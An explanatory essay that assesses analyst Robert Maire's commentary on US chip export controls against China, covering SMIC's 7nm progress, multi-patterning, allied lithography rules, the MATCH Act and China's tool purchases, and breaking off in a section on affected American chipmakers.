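# Robert Maire on US chip export controls, China and AI chip demand

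## Who is Robert Maire, and how did he read the first US controls?

Robert Maire is a former Wall Street analyst who writes about the companies that make chipmaking machines. He runs an advisory firm, Semiconductor Advisors, and publishes its notes on SemiWiki, a website for the chip industry. Much of his writing since 2022 has been about US export controls, rules that ban firms from selling certain goods or services abroad or require them to get a government licence first. The US government has used these rules to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Maire argues that the controls leak, that fear of them led Chinese chipmakers to buy more machines, and that demand for AI chips hides weakness in the rest of the industry. When the first sweeping controls arrived in October 2022, though, he mainly worried that the toolmakers (chiefly ASML, Applied Materials, Lam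 Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron) were about to lose much of their business in China, their biggest market.

### Career and clients

Maire earned degrees in electrical engineering and computer science from the State University of New York at Stony Brook, then worked in information technology at Bankers Trust and Morgan Stanley, according to The Wall Street Transcript, an investors' publication. At Morgan Stanley he moved into research and began covering chip equipment. He worked at Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette from 1996, then at Bear Stearns, and joined Needham in May 2004. According to a biography published by SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, he was among the first Wall Street analysts to cover the sector and raised billions of dollars for companies including Applied Materials, KLA and ASML. Those three are among the companies with the most to lose from export controls, and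 he writes about them often.

Semiconductor Advisors is a registered investment adviser, which in the United States means a firm that is paid for advice on securities and is registered with a federal or state regulator. It owes a duty of loyalty to its clients, but not to other people who read its free notes. The firm says it sells research and consulting to both investors and companies in the semiconductor industry, so Maire's customers may include businesses he assesses.

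This explains why his notes usually end with a passage on "the stocks". A client who owns shares in Lam wants to know whether to keep them, and the rest of the note, including the geopolitics, leads up to that answer. With this focus, Maire tends to judge a rule by its effect on toolmakers' revenue over the next few quarters, which is a poor gauge of whether the rule slows China's chip industry over ten years. He also competes for attention, and his headlines tend to be dramatic. But he shows little sign of promoting companies he once raised money for, and through most of 2022 he told readers to stay away from the whole group.

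### How a fab makes a chip, and who sells it the tools

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits one thin layer at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition tool lays a film over the wafer. A scanner then prints a pattern by shining light through a stencil onto a light-sensitive coating, a step called lithography. An etch tool cuts away the film wherever the pattern has left it bare. Inspection tools measure the result and look for defects. The fab repeats these steps for dozens of layers, and a fault in any layer can ruin the chip. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and much of the skill in running a fab is in raising it.

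Engineers sort chip technology into generations, or nodes, with names such as 28nm, 14nm, 7nm and 5nm. The number of nanometres once matched a real dimension on the chip, but now it is a label. A smaller number means a newer generation that packs more transistors into the same area. Around 16nm and 14nm, manufacturers also switched from flat transistors to ones with a raised fin, called FinFETs. US regulators later used that change as a marker.

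Tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to congressional testimony by McGuire (2025). Very few countries make the best ones. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam and KLA are together strong in deposition, etch and inspection. Tokyo Electron is Japanese. ASML, in the Netherlands, dominates lithography. Xie (2020) reported in *Can China Become Self-reliant in Semiconductors?* that no other company makes scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), the most advanced kind. China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), ordered an EUV scanner in 2018 but never received it. It relied on Applied Materials, Lam and ASML for the rest of its equipment, according to eeNews Europe's *US hits SMIC with embargo as expected*.

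### "Dead Fab Walking?"

Maire based his most dramatic early forecast on that dependence. In September 2020 the Commerce Department told American companies that their exports to SMIC might end up with the Chinese military, and that they would need licences to sell SMIC certain products. By late November the press was reporting that the Defense Department would go further and put SMIC on its own blacklist.

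On 1 December, Maire (2020) asked in *Noose tightens on SMIC* whether the company was a "Dead Fab Walking". He expected the coming blacklist to cut SMIC off completely, overriding any licence. He thought SMIC would stay at roughly 14nm at best, then slide backwards as machines broke down without American parts or engineers to fix them. His model was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory start-up whose American suppliers flew home the day after Washington cut it off in 2018.

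Maire considered whether SMIC could make up for lacking the finest scanners by using multi-patterning. This technique splits one dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints or etches them in turn, producing a finer result than the scanner could manage in a single exposure. Maire thought this would fail because every extra pass needs more deposition and etching, and SMIC would not have enough deposition and etching tools. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC and a few Japanese suppliers could fill only part of the gap.

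Readers told Maire that he had misunderstood and that the blacklist covered only SMIC's shares. On 18 December, Commerce confirmed that it was adding SMIC to its own trade blacklist, the Entity List (Alper, Shepardson and Pamuk, 2020, *U.S. blacklists dozens of Chinese firms including SMIC*). US firms need a licence to supply companies on that list. Two days after Commerce's confirmation, Maire announced that the government had confirmed his prediction.

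About half of Maire's reading proved right. The U.S. Department of Commerce said it would presumptively refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm or below. It would judge everything else case by case, as the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out in *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*. An etch tool that works at both 14nm and 7nm is not uniquely required for 7nm, so its maker might still get a licence. SMIC's fabs kept running, and the company later produced a 7nm chip using multi-patterning, the route Maire had doubted. Jinhua was a weak guide to what would happen to SMIC because, by Maire's own description, it failed before it became a working fab, while SMIC already had customers and a stock of machines.

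Other guesses in the same note were better. He expected Washington to target China's advanced memory fabs next, and two years later it did. He also warned that a blacklist with a few months' delay would be ineffective, because SMIC would use the time to stock up. He would often make versions of this argument later.

In October 2022 Maire wrote that he had been warning about a US-China conflict over chips for seven or eight years, longer than anyone he knew of. That would mean he started in 2014 or 2015, soon after Beijing issued its plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates that plan to 2014, so he may well have been early. He got the direction of the effect on SMIC right but badly misjudged its severity.

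### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, required licences for sending China the most powerful computing chips, the kind that AI systems run on, and for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also added certain chipmaking tools to its control list and required licences for supplies to any fab in China making chips above a set level. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the thresholds: logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16nm or 14nm and below, DRAM (working memory) at 18nm or below, and NAND (storage memory) with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned fabs faced a "presumption of denial", while multinationals' fabs in China would get a case-by-case review. Americans needed a licence even to help such a fab develop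 or produce chips, whatever the origin of the equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the stated purpose as keeping China from using advanced chips for weapons, military modernisation and surveillance.

Maire had expected something like this, but he got one important point wrong. That summer, Lam's managers told investors that the government had notified them of new limits on shipments to Chinese fabs operating below 14nm. Maire (2022), in *LRCX* (Lam's stock ticker), decided that they had misspoken. He reasoned that the limit must apply to tools, because it would be "stupid" to let some fabs in China buy machines that others could not. BIS did list some tools, but it also set limits that depended on which fab was buying.

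### A "nuke", but no earthquake

Chip stocks fell hard. On 13 October, Maire (2022) told readers in *Semiconductor China Syndrome Meltdown and Mayhem* that Commerce had dropped a "100 page nuke" on the industry, and said the loss of China was like an oil embargo, but worse. But later in the note, he called the rules "far from the earthquake" that investors and analysts were describing.

The two statements are more consistent than they seem, because the first is about share prices and alarm, while the second is about technology. Maire recalled that when he worked on SMIC's 2004 stock market listing, the United States kept China to "N-2", two nodes behind the newest. The restriction faded, but China stayed about two nodes behind because its fabs could not advance any faster. He therefore thought Washington was formalizing a gap that already existed.

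The comparison with N-2 is partly right. By Maire's count, SMIC was the only Chinese company working below 14nm at the time, and not in any volume, so toolmakers had few leading-edge sales in China to lose. But the comparison understates the rules, because the N-2 limit rises by one node each time the leading chipmakers advance, while the 2022 limit is fixed. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading foundry, was already selling 5nm chips in volume, so the old formula would have let China buy tools for 10nm, two nodes behind. Under the new rules, Chinese-owned fabs could expect to be refused tools for 14nm, and the gap would widen with every generation.

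His two analytical points have held up better than the history. One was that 14nm is "a very fuzzy line". A deposition chamber that coats wafers for 28nm chips may also work at 14nm, and even an advanced chip has many coarse layers that older machines can handle. A regulator who wants to stop 14nm production might therefore restrict only the scanners that set the line width, or also the deposition and etch tools, or even the inspection tools that check the others' work. Maire could not tell from the text how far BIS meant to go.

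The fab thresholds that Maire had dismissed in August partly solved this problem for BIS. They depend on what the factory makes, so nobody has to decide which node an etcher belongs to. The same machine can go to a 28nm fab but not to a 14nm one. However, someone now has to know what goes on inside the factory. The rules for the tools themselves also took time to become clear. In the spring of 2023, Lam told investors that a government clarification let it ship products it had assumed it could not, according to AllMind AI's *Q3 2023 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call*. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2024 BIS added controls on "node-agnostic" tools, which serve both old and new generations of chips.

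Maire's other point was that everything would depend on licensing. He wrote that the effect could range from almost nothing to a virtual ban, and that anyone who claimed to know the exact impact was lying. Companies would find out over the following months, one application at a time. He slightly overstated the government's freedom, since the published rules included a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs. Still, a year later the China scholar Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, judged that licensing for chipmaking equipment had been "surprisingly loose". A reader who relied on the thresholds alone would have expected much worse for the toolmakers than one who accepted Maire's point about licensing.

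### Falling orders

Three days later, on 16 October, Maire (2022) did not quite follow his own advice. He wrote in *Chip Train Wreck Worsens* that toolmakers were losing "much of" their largest market overnight. He was writing after TSMC, their largest customer, cut its planned capital spending for 2022 to about $36 billion from at least $40 billion, as Bloomberg's *TSMC Cuts Capital Spending 10% In A Warning For Tech Sector* reported. The shortage of chips had turned into a glut, and Maire expected some companies to lower their revenue forecasts by about 20 per cent. The one perverse consolation he saw was that an embargo on tools for China would in time reduce the supply of chips.

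In the same note, Maire wrote that China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which go into the coatings of deposition and etch chambers, or by blocking exports of sub-assemblies, such as the power supplies that Advanced Energy built in China for American toolmakers. Beijing later restricted gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and in July 2025 Washington dropped licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service.

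On 27 October Maire said the controls would cut Lam's China sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and that the whole industry's spending on wafer fabrication equipment would drop by more than 20 per cent. Both figures came from Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, who had given them to analysts on 19 October, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Lam took in about $5.1 billion that quarter, 30 per cent of it, or roughly $1.5 billion, from China. At that pace, its Chinese revenue would be about $6 billion a year, so Lam expected the rules to cost it between a third and two fifths of its Chinese business. That would be a heavy loss, about a tenth of total revenue, but Lam would keep most of its sales in China. Archer also said that memory makers, who were cutting back because demand had collapsed, would account for a large part of the fall in industry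 spending.

In his headline, Maire blamed both China and the downcycle, the glut phase of the industry's recurring swing between shortage and surplus. In late January 2023, when Lam announced it would cut 7 per cent of its workforce, Maire (2023), in *Lam chops guidance, outlook, headcount*, blamed memory chips. Lam still stood by its $2 billion to $2.5 billion estimate of the export rules' impact, Bloomberg's *Lam Research to Cut 7% of Workforce After Forecast Disappoints* (2023) reported. Within a few months, Lam told investors that Chinese demand for older-generation tools was picking up, the first sign of a buying spree that neither Lam nor Maire had forecast in October.

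## Why did he conclude that the controls leaked?

In late January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to jointly restrict sales of some chipmaking tools to China. Until then, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could sell much of what the October 2022 rules barred American toolmakers from selling. In a SemiWiki note on 1 February, Maire wrote that the joint ban was likely to be "very effective". Companies from the three countries make the vast majority of the world's chipmaking tools, and he said China would need decades to copy them. A Chinese firm might reproduce some deposition and etch machines, but it would have no lens supplier to match Zeiss or Nikon, and nothing like the millions of lines of code that a KLA inspection tool uses to analyse defects.

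Maire had read that the ban would cover immersion DUV, the generation of lithography before EUV. These scanners shine 193nm deep ultraviolet light through a film of water that sharpens the image. He reasoned that without them, China could not use multi-patterning to imitate EUV and would fall back to about 28nm. Less than eight months later, he asked whether the United States had already lost the chip war.

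### What the Dutch and Japanese rules covered

The Dutch rules were narrower than Maire had expected. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a licence to export its NXT:2000i scanner and later immersion models, but not its older ones, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). The rules separated scanners by overlay, a measure of how accurately a scanner places one pattern on top of another. Fuller reports that the Dutch limit was 1.5nm, which exempted the NXT:1980Di, a machine he considered good enough for 10nm logic chips. Ma (2023) reported in *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year end* that ASML had licences to keep shipping even the newer models to China until the end of the year.

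In October 2023 Washington set a stricter overlay limit of 2.4nm and applied it to any scanner with American content, which brought the 1980Di under the controls. However, the restriction applied only to "a limited number of advanced production facilities", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). The Dutch government took over licensing of the 1980i and the older 1970i in September 2024.

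Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool on 23 July 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China* reported that these included all immersion scanners. But Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains that Japan did not control re-exports, so a buyer in a third country could generally re-export a machine. Maire's 28nm forecast had assumed a complete ban on immersion scanners, which never took effect.

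### The chip in Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G smartphone, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. American rules had largely cut Huawei off from advanced chips since 2020. James reported in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that the phone's processor was made with SMIC's second-generation 7nm process.

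On 20 September, in *Has U.S. already lost Chip war to China?*, Maire (2023) explained how SMIC could make 7nm chips without EUV, although many people had assumed that a chipmaker without it would get stuck at 14nm or 10nm. When the leading manufacturers began work on 7nm, around 2013, nobody knew whether EUV would be ready, so they developed one process that used it and another that used multi-patterning instead. SMIC could follow the second route, probably with help from engineers it had hired from TSMC. Multi-patterning requires advanced deposition, etch and inspection tools. Since SMIC had made 7nm chips, Maire concluded that it must have had these tools and that the controls were therefore "very porous".

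Maire had used the same premise in December 2020 to predict that SMIC would fail. After SMIC succeeded, he used it to conclude that the controls had leaked. The premise is sound. Industry experts told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Chinese toolmakers together could not supply even 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment a 7nm fab needs. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* adds that every 7nm fab in the world relies on controlled American technology.

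### How a 38nm scanner makes a 7nm chip

The smallest feature a scanner can print is k1 × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens collects. k1 covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best immersion scanners use 193nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so their theoretical limit is about 36nm, and in practice they reach about 38nm. Each 38nm line needs a gap beside it, so the smallest pitch, the width of a line plus its gap, is about 76nm.

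Advanced chips need finer patterns than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* gives the tightest metal wiring pitch in TSMC's chips as 64nm at the 16nm node, 40nm at 7nm and 28nm at 5nm. A fab can reach these pitches by printing widely spaced lines and then multiplying them. It coats the lines, including their sides, with a thin film, etches the film off the flat surfaces and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls where each line stood, so the pitch is half what the scanner printed. Repeating the process halves it again.

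| TSMC node | Tightest metal pitch | Pitch to print if the fab halves it once | Pitch to print if the fab halves it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | 64nm | 128nm | 256nm |
| 7nm | 40nm | 80nm | 160nm |
| 5nm | 28nm | 56nm (too fine for the scanner) | 112nm |

Each halving takes more deposition and etching but no finer exposure, so Maire looked beyond the scanner to the other tools. He expected SMIC to reach 5nm without EUV because, as the table shows, the scanner only has to print a pitch of 112nm. The difficulty comes afterwards, when the fab must cut the lines into separate wires and align each cut to within a few nanometres. Maire accepted that 5nm chips made this way would cost more than EUV ones and probably have lower yields, since each added step could ruin the wafer.

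The same arithmetic counts against his February forecast. SemiAnalysis calculated that even a dry scanner, which uses no water and has an NA of 0.93, could print the 160nm pitch that 7nm requires. For 14nm-class chips, even older scanners would suffice, and doubling the cost of lithography would raise the cost of each wafer by only about 19 per cent. A full immersion ban would have made advanced chips more expensive and harder to produce, but it would not have made 28nm a physical limit.

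American regulators made their own mistake with the formula. They meant their original rule to cover scanners that could resolve 45nm, but it required exporters to assume a k1 of 0.35. As Fuller points out, that gives 50nm for an immersion scanner, so the rule did not cover machines that can print 38nm.

### Software switches and smaller wafers

Maire also described how advanced tools could reach China under rules that allowed only older ones. Toolmakers often stop producing older models, he wrote, so a fab that orders equipment for a mature node may get a current machine with software limits. The difference between a basic tool and an advanced one is often just a "software switch", so a customer who can undo the setting can get around the restriction.

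He named no fab that had done this. Still, Fuller thought that under strict enforcement ASML and Nikon would probably sell China the 1980Di and similar scanners with software that prevented 7nm work. Maire had called lithography the one area with a clear line, between EUV and 193nm machines, but software limits would make the line less clear there too.

His remedy was to let China buy only tools for 200mm wafers. Advanced fabs use 300mm wafers, and a regulator can check wafer size far more easily than the settings of an etcher. Two years later, in *Protecting the Foundation*, former White House official McGuire (2025) similarly asked Congress to support a countrywide ban on all tools that can process 300mm wafers, because advanced chipmaking uses only that size.

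Such a rule would be simple to enforce, but it would also slow China's production of ordinary chips, because most fabs that can work at 90nm or below use 300mm tools. McGuire wants that because he fears China will dominate the market for mature chips. The toolmakers Maire covers would lose much of their largest market.

### Where SMIC got its tools

The timing weakens Maire's argument that the controls leaked. In July 2022, three months before the October rules, TechInsights found a chip made with SMIC's first 7nm process in a Bitcoin-mining machine. CSIS says that SMIC may have been selling such chips as early as July 2021, and that it had been developing the improved process used in the phone since at least early 2020. SMIC already had a 14nm production line in 2019, and chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of their equipment between these nodes. It therefore had nearly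 all the tools it needed before October 2022. The phone is also not evidence about the Dutch rules, which took effect three days after its launch.

The 2020 restrictions on SMIC failed because almost no tool met their test of being "uniquely required" for advanced chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, according to a Reuters count that CSIS cites. Much of the equipment was therefore sold with Washington's approval rather than leaked.

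Maire contrasted SMIC's success with the position of GlobalFoundries, a US-based chipmaker that had stayed at 14nm. But by his own account GlobalFoundries gave up EUV and research voluntarily, so its staying at 14nm is little evidence of how hard 7nm is.

The evidence of leaks after October 2022 is better. A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that regulators widely approved licences with little regard for their own technical standards. Fuller found that SMIC ordered machines for its older fabs that could plausibly be used only in its advanced Shanghai fab, and that outside vendors bought spare parts for SMIC.

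Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, where an automated track carries wafers between them. One fab was on the Entity List, but the other could import tools for older chips. They also reported that Lam could not ship an etch chamber to China from the United States, but could legally ship the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans were involved. According to McGuire, the US government extended its rules in December 2024 to cover such sales by overseas subsidiaries.

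It is less certain how much SMIC obtained illegally. One of CSIS's industry sources called the diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said rumours that whole machines were diverted were entirely false. Some help was plainly legal. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that allied companies still serviced machines at advanced Chinese fabs, and that China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. Maire was right that the controls leaked, though he could not have proved it from the phone.

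### Had the United States lost?

Maire put SMIC about five years behind TSMC, close enough for 5G, and thought 5nm would bring it "firmly into AI applications". He wrote that if the aim was to keep China out of both fields, the war was already lost.

Maire admitted that he did not know SMIC's yield. CSIS's sources put it at roughly 50 per cent, against 76 per cent for TSMC's early 7nm production in 2017. One source said that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month at 14nm and 7nm combined, and used about a third of that capacity for 7nm. At CSIS's figure of 550 phone chips per wafer and a 50 per cent yield, SMIC would make about 38 million working chips a year. Huawei hoped to sell 60 million phones in 2024. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* reported Raimondo's statement that there was "no evidence" that China could make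 the chips at scale, but tens of millions a year would be a substantial output.

The chip closely resembled Huawei's 2020 processor, which TSMC had made at 5nm when Huawei could still buy from it, but ran at lower speeds, according to Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips*. When yields are low, large AI processors are harder to make than phone chips, because a single defect wastes more of the wafer.

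Eight days before Maire's note, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) had also declared that the controls were failing, in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. By October 2024, in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel and his new co-authors called them effective but in need of updates and stronger enforcement. McGuire's figures support the later judgement. China was two generations behind the leading makers of logic chips in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. Its best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one.

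Maire judged the policy by whether it kept China out of 5G and AI altogether. That is a much harder test than the goal the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had set before the October 2022 rules, which was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Leaky controls can still serve that goal by slowing a rival down.

### Taiwan's shield

Maire also changed his mind about Taiwan. The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan is safer because the world, especially the United States, depends on TSMC's chips. In February 2023 he called Taiwan a "hollow" prize because TSMC's fabs would soon stop working without foreign toolmakers. But he warned that China might put a small missile into each fab to deprive everyone else of chips.

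By September Maire thought China might gain from destroying Taiwan's chip fabs with a few missiles. China had its own 7nm chips, while the United States had no domestic foundry that could make advanced AI or 5G chips for other companies. He argued that the strike would therefore hurt America more than China, and that Washington would have little reason to defend Taiwan once the fabs were gone.

This greatly overestimates SMIC. By McGuire's count, China imported $385 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than oil or any other good. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other Chinese companies, which contradicts Maire's claim that China was "essentially cut off from TSMC". Destroying the fabs would have hurt Chinese manufacturers as well as American ones.

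### SMIC's next node and a Chinese EUV machine

Maire's forecast of 5nm chips without EUV has nearly come true. By October 2024, SMIC was making AI processors for Huawei on a process called N+3, which Patel and colleagues put at roughly 6nm. In late 2025, N+3 appeared in a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, though the chip's features were still coarser than those of TSMC's 5nm chips. In November 2025, McGuire said China still could not make anything better than 7nm at scale.

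Maire's claim that copying the tools would take decades looks less secure now. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip, and the government wanted working chips by 2028. A prototype is still far from a machine that can run day and night in a fab. ASML's chief executive had estimated that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's best tools, but even that is much sooner than Maire's "not in most of our lifetimes".

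### The MATCH Act

In September 2023 Maire had urged Washington to restrict every kind of tool instead of putting the whole burden on ASML. A bill now before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, goes part of the way. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026. It would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, Washington would extend its own controls to their companies.

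The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) comes close to what Maire wanted for restricted fabs. It calls for allies to refuse licences for all the equipment it covers, and for servicing the machines those fabs already have. For the rest of China, it still relies heavily on restricting lithography. Lawmakers have removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures, and the bill does not adopt the 200mm limit. A Chinese company outside the restricted group could therefore still buy many of the deposition and etch tools that make multi-patterning possible.

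The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and in July the bill's supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in late November that this link had made the bill much more likely to pass and that his priority was to undo the link, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales.

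On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported on 2 December that the EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, had said Europe's existing controls worked and there was "no leakage". Congress had not yet decided on the U.S. bill.

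## What did he expect China's tool buying to do to American chipmakers?

Many of the machines that China bought after October 2022 made older types of chips, so toolmakers could sell them legally. Maire thought these sales would hurt American companies too. In *The Coming China Chipocalypse*, published on 15 November 2023, he argued that the sanctions had "scared" China into buying far more tools than it needed, and that the chips made with them would flood the market. He expected Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, and GlobalFoundries to suffer most.

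China had just accounted for 48 per cent of Lam's quarterly sales, 46 per cent of ASML's and 43 per cent of KLA's. Lam's revenue that quarter was $3.48 billion, according to a summary on SemiWiki, so about $1.7 billion came from China. A year earlier, Lam had warned that the controls would cost it billions there.

### From frightened buyers to cheap chips

Maire reasoned that a country buying nearly half the world's chipmaking tools would soon make far more chips. He called the industry "somewhat of a zero sum game". A carmaker needs a certain number of chips per car, and cheaper chips will not lead it to build many more cars. A chip made in China therefore replaces one that a fab in the United States, Japan or Korea would have made. He allowed that memory was a partial exception, because customers buy more of it when the price falls.

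In May 2023, after China restricted purchases from Micron, Maire had used the same idea to play down the threat. He compared memory to oil, saying that a buyer who refuses one producer's oil has to buy another's, which leaves other customers looking for supplies. The two arguments are compatible because a boycott only redirects sales, while new fabs add supply.

He then turned to prices, which in a glut can fall to marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip. As an invented example, suppose a chip needs 40 cents' worth of materials, labour and electricity, and the fab must earn another 50 cents per chip to recover the cost of its machines. At a price of 60 cents, the fab loses 30 cents on every chip. But it has already paid for the machines, so if it stopped production it would lose the full 50 cents. It should therefore keep producing unless the price drops below 40 cents. A rival that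 has not yet bought its machines needs at least 90 cents, so it will not build a fab.

Maire thought Chinese tool orders threatened Micron's planned fabs in Idaho and New York. He also expected Chinese companies to accept very low prices for longer than their competitors, because they cared more about market share than quarterly earnings. He thought GlobalFoundries was exposed because it made middling chips that SMIC could also make, while Intel was safer because it still competed at the leading edge.

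Maire expected toolmakers to do well for a time. He wrote that China probably supplied more than half of their profits because it paid higher prices than TSMC, Samsung or Intel. He gave no figures, but the claim fits his observation in August 2024 that slower Chinese sales were hurting Applied Materials' gross margin. He thought China would later replace foreign tools with its own.

### Why China bought so much

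China's 48 per cent share of Lam's sales overstates the buying spree. Lam's Chinese sales had grown by only about a tenth from their level just before the October 2022 rules, which was about $1.5 billion a quarter. Its sales everywhere else had halved, from about $3.6 billion to $1.8 billion. If sales elsewhere had held steady, China's share would have been 32 per cent.

The surge was much larger across the industry. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that China spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose from about 25 per cent to 39 per cent, and weak sales elsewhere account for only about a quarter of that rise.

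Some of the machines delivered in 2023 were probably old orders, and Chinese fabs may have placed some of them before Washington published its rules. Maire reported in November 2022 that Applied was short of parts and its backlog was growing, and in January 2024 that China made up a big part of KLA's backlog.

China had also wanted a larger chip industry for years. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the aim of self-sufficiency in chip technology to a 2006 government plan. A 2015 roadmap set targets for replacing foreign tools, including a Chinese-made immersion scanner by 2025 and a Chinese-made EUV scanner by 2030. Every year from 2016, the three big American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere.

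Even so, CSIS thinks the most likely explanation for the strong sales is that Chinese chipmakers bought early, fearing that Washington would tighten the rules again. In August 2024 a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. Fear of controls also hurt American suppliers. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology, although no significant US controls yet applied to the company. More than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff worked on the campaign full time.

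However, Maire wrote that China had bought tools it would never otherwise have bought, whereas CSIS thinks China mostly bought tools sooner than it otherwise would have. If CSIS is right, a slump should have followed.

### The slump that Maire expected

By late 2024, Maire thought China already had too much capacity for older chips. In *More Headwinds*, Maire (2024) passed on SMIC's warning that this excess would reduce Chinese tool orders. He wrote that China was "up to their eyeballs in equipment" and had not even switched some of it on.

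In August 2025, under the headline "AMAT China Collapse", Maire attributed a $500 million hit to Applied Materials to China and another $500 million to changes in TSMC's building schedule. Applied had forecast that quarterly revenue would fall from $7.3 billion to about $6.7 billion, which is less than the two hits combined. If his figures are right, Applied must have expected other business to make up the difference. Applied's finance chief said Chinese chipmakers had paused orders while they absorbed their older-generation capacity, according to TrendForce.

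Export rules caused part of the damage. Applied's forecast assumed that Washington would approve none of its pending licence applications. TrendForce (2025) had reported in May that Applied also had to stop servicing machines for some Chinese customers, which would cost it $400 million in sales that year.

The collapse did not spread to the whole market. SEMI reported a "notable rise" in shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025. The figures below come from the Japanese toolmakers' association SEAJ (2026) and TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*.

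| Period | Tool sales in China | Tool sales elsewhere | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | $67.6 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | $85.8 billion | 37% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $11.0 billion | $25.6 billion | 30% |

China's share fell because other countries bought more, the reverse of what had happened at Lam in 2023. Taiwan's purchases rose by 90 per cent in 2025. China's spending hardly changed that year, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was 7 per cent higher than a year earlier.

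State policy is a simpler explanation than stockpiling for most of the two years of steady spending. State-owned companies supplied 69 per cent of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the government's main chip fund had recently put in at least another $48 billion. Washington's promise to update the controls every year did give Chinese companies a reason to keep buying early, but stockpiling alone cannot easily explain steady spending, because a fab that buys next year's machines now should need fewer next year.

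Maire's warning that toolmakers would eventually lose Chinese customers looks sound. CSIS estimated that Chinese suppliers provided 9.6 per cent by value of the tools bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 per cent. By September 2026 it was about 23 per cent, and Chinese machines made up 35 per cent of those installed, according to figures from the Chinese research firm JW Insights reported by 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. These estimates may not use the same method, but the increase is large. The toolmaker AMEC had orders worth more than 18 billion yuan and was quoting delivery dates in 2027, according to 张 (2026), in *半导体设备企业三季报*.

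With total spending flat, that growth probably meant fewer sales for foreign toolmakers. In February 2025 Maire suspected that Applied was losing market share in China, on top of the sales it lost to export rules. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, complained that foreign rivals could sell where Applied could not, according to *Applied Materials Take Big Hit from Curbs to China Exports*.

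### Which American chipmakers suffered?

The forecast was more accurate for older logic chips than for memory. By early 2025 Chinese fabs were undercutting Western prices for these older chips and looked likely to take up to 28 per cent of the market that year, as AleksandarK reported in *Chinese Mature Nodes Undercut Western Silicon Pricing*. That is a single trade report, but SMIC's warning and the pause in orders at Applied also point to a glut.

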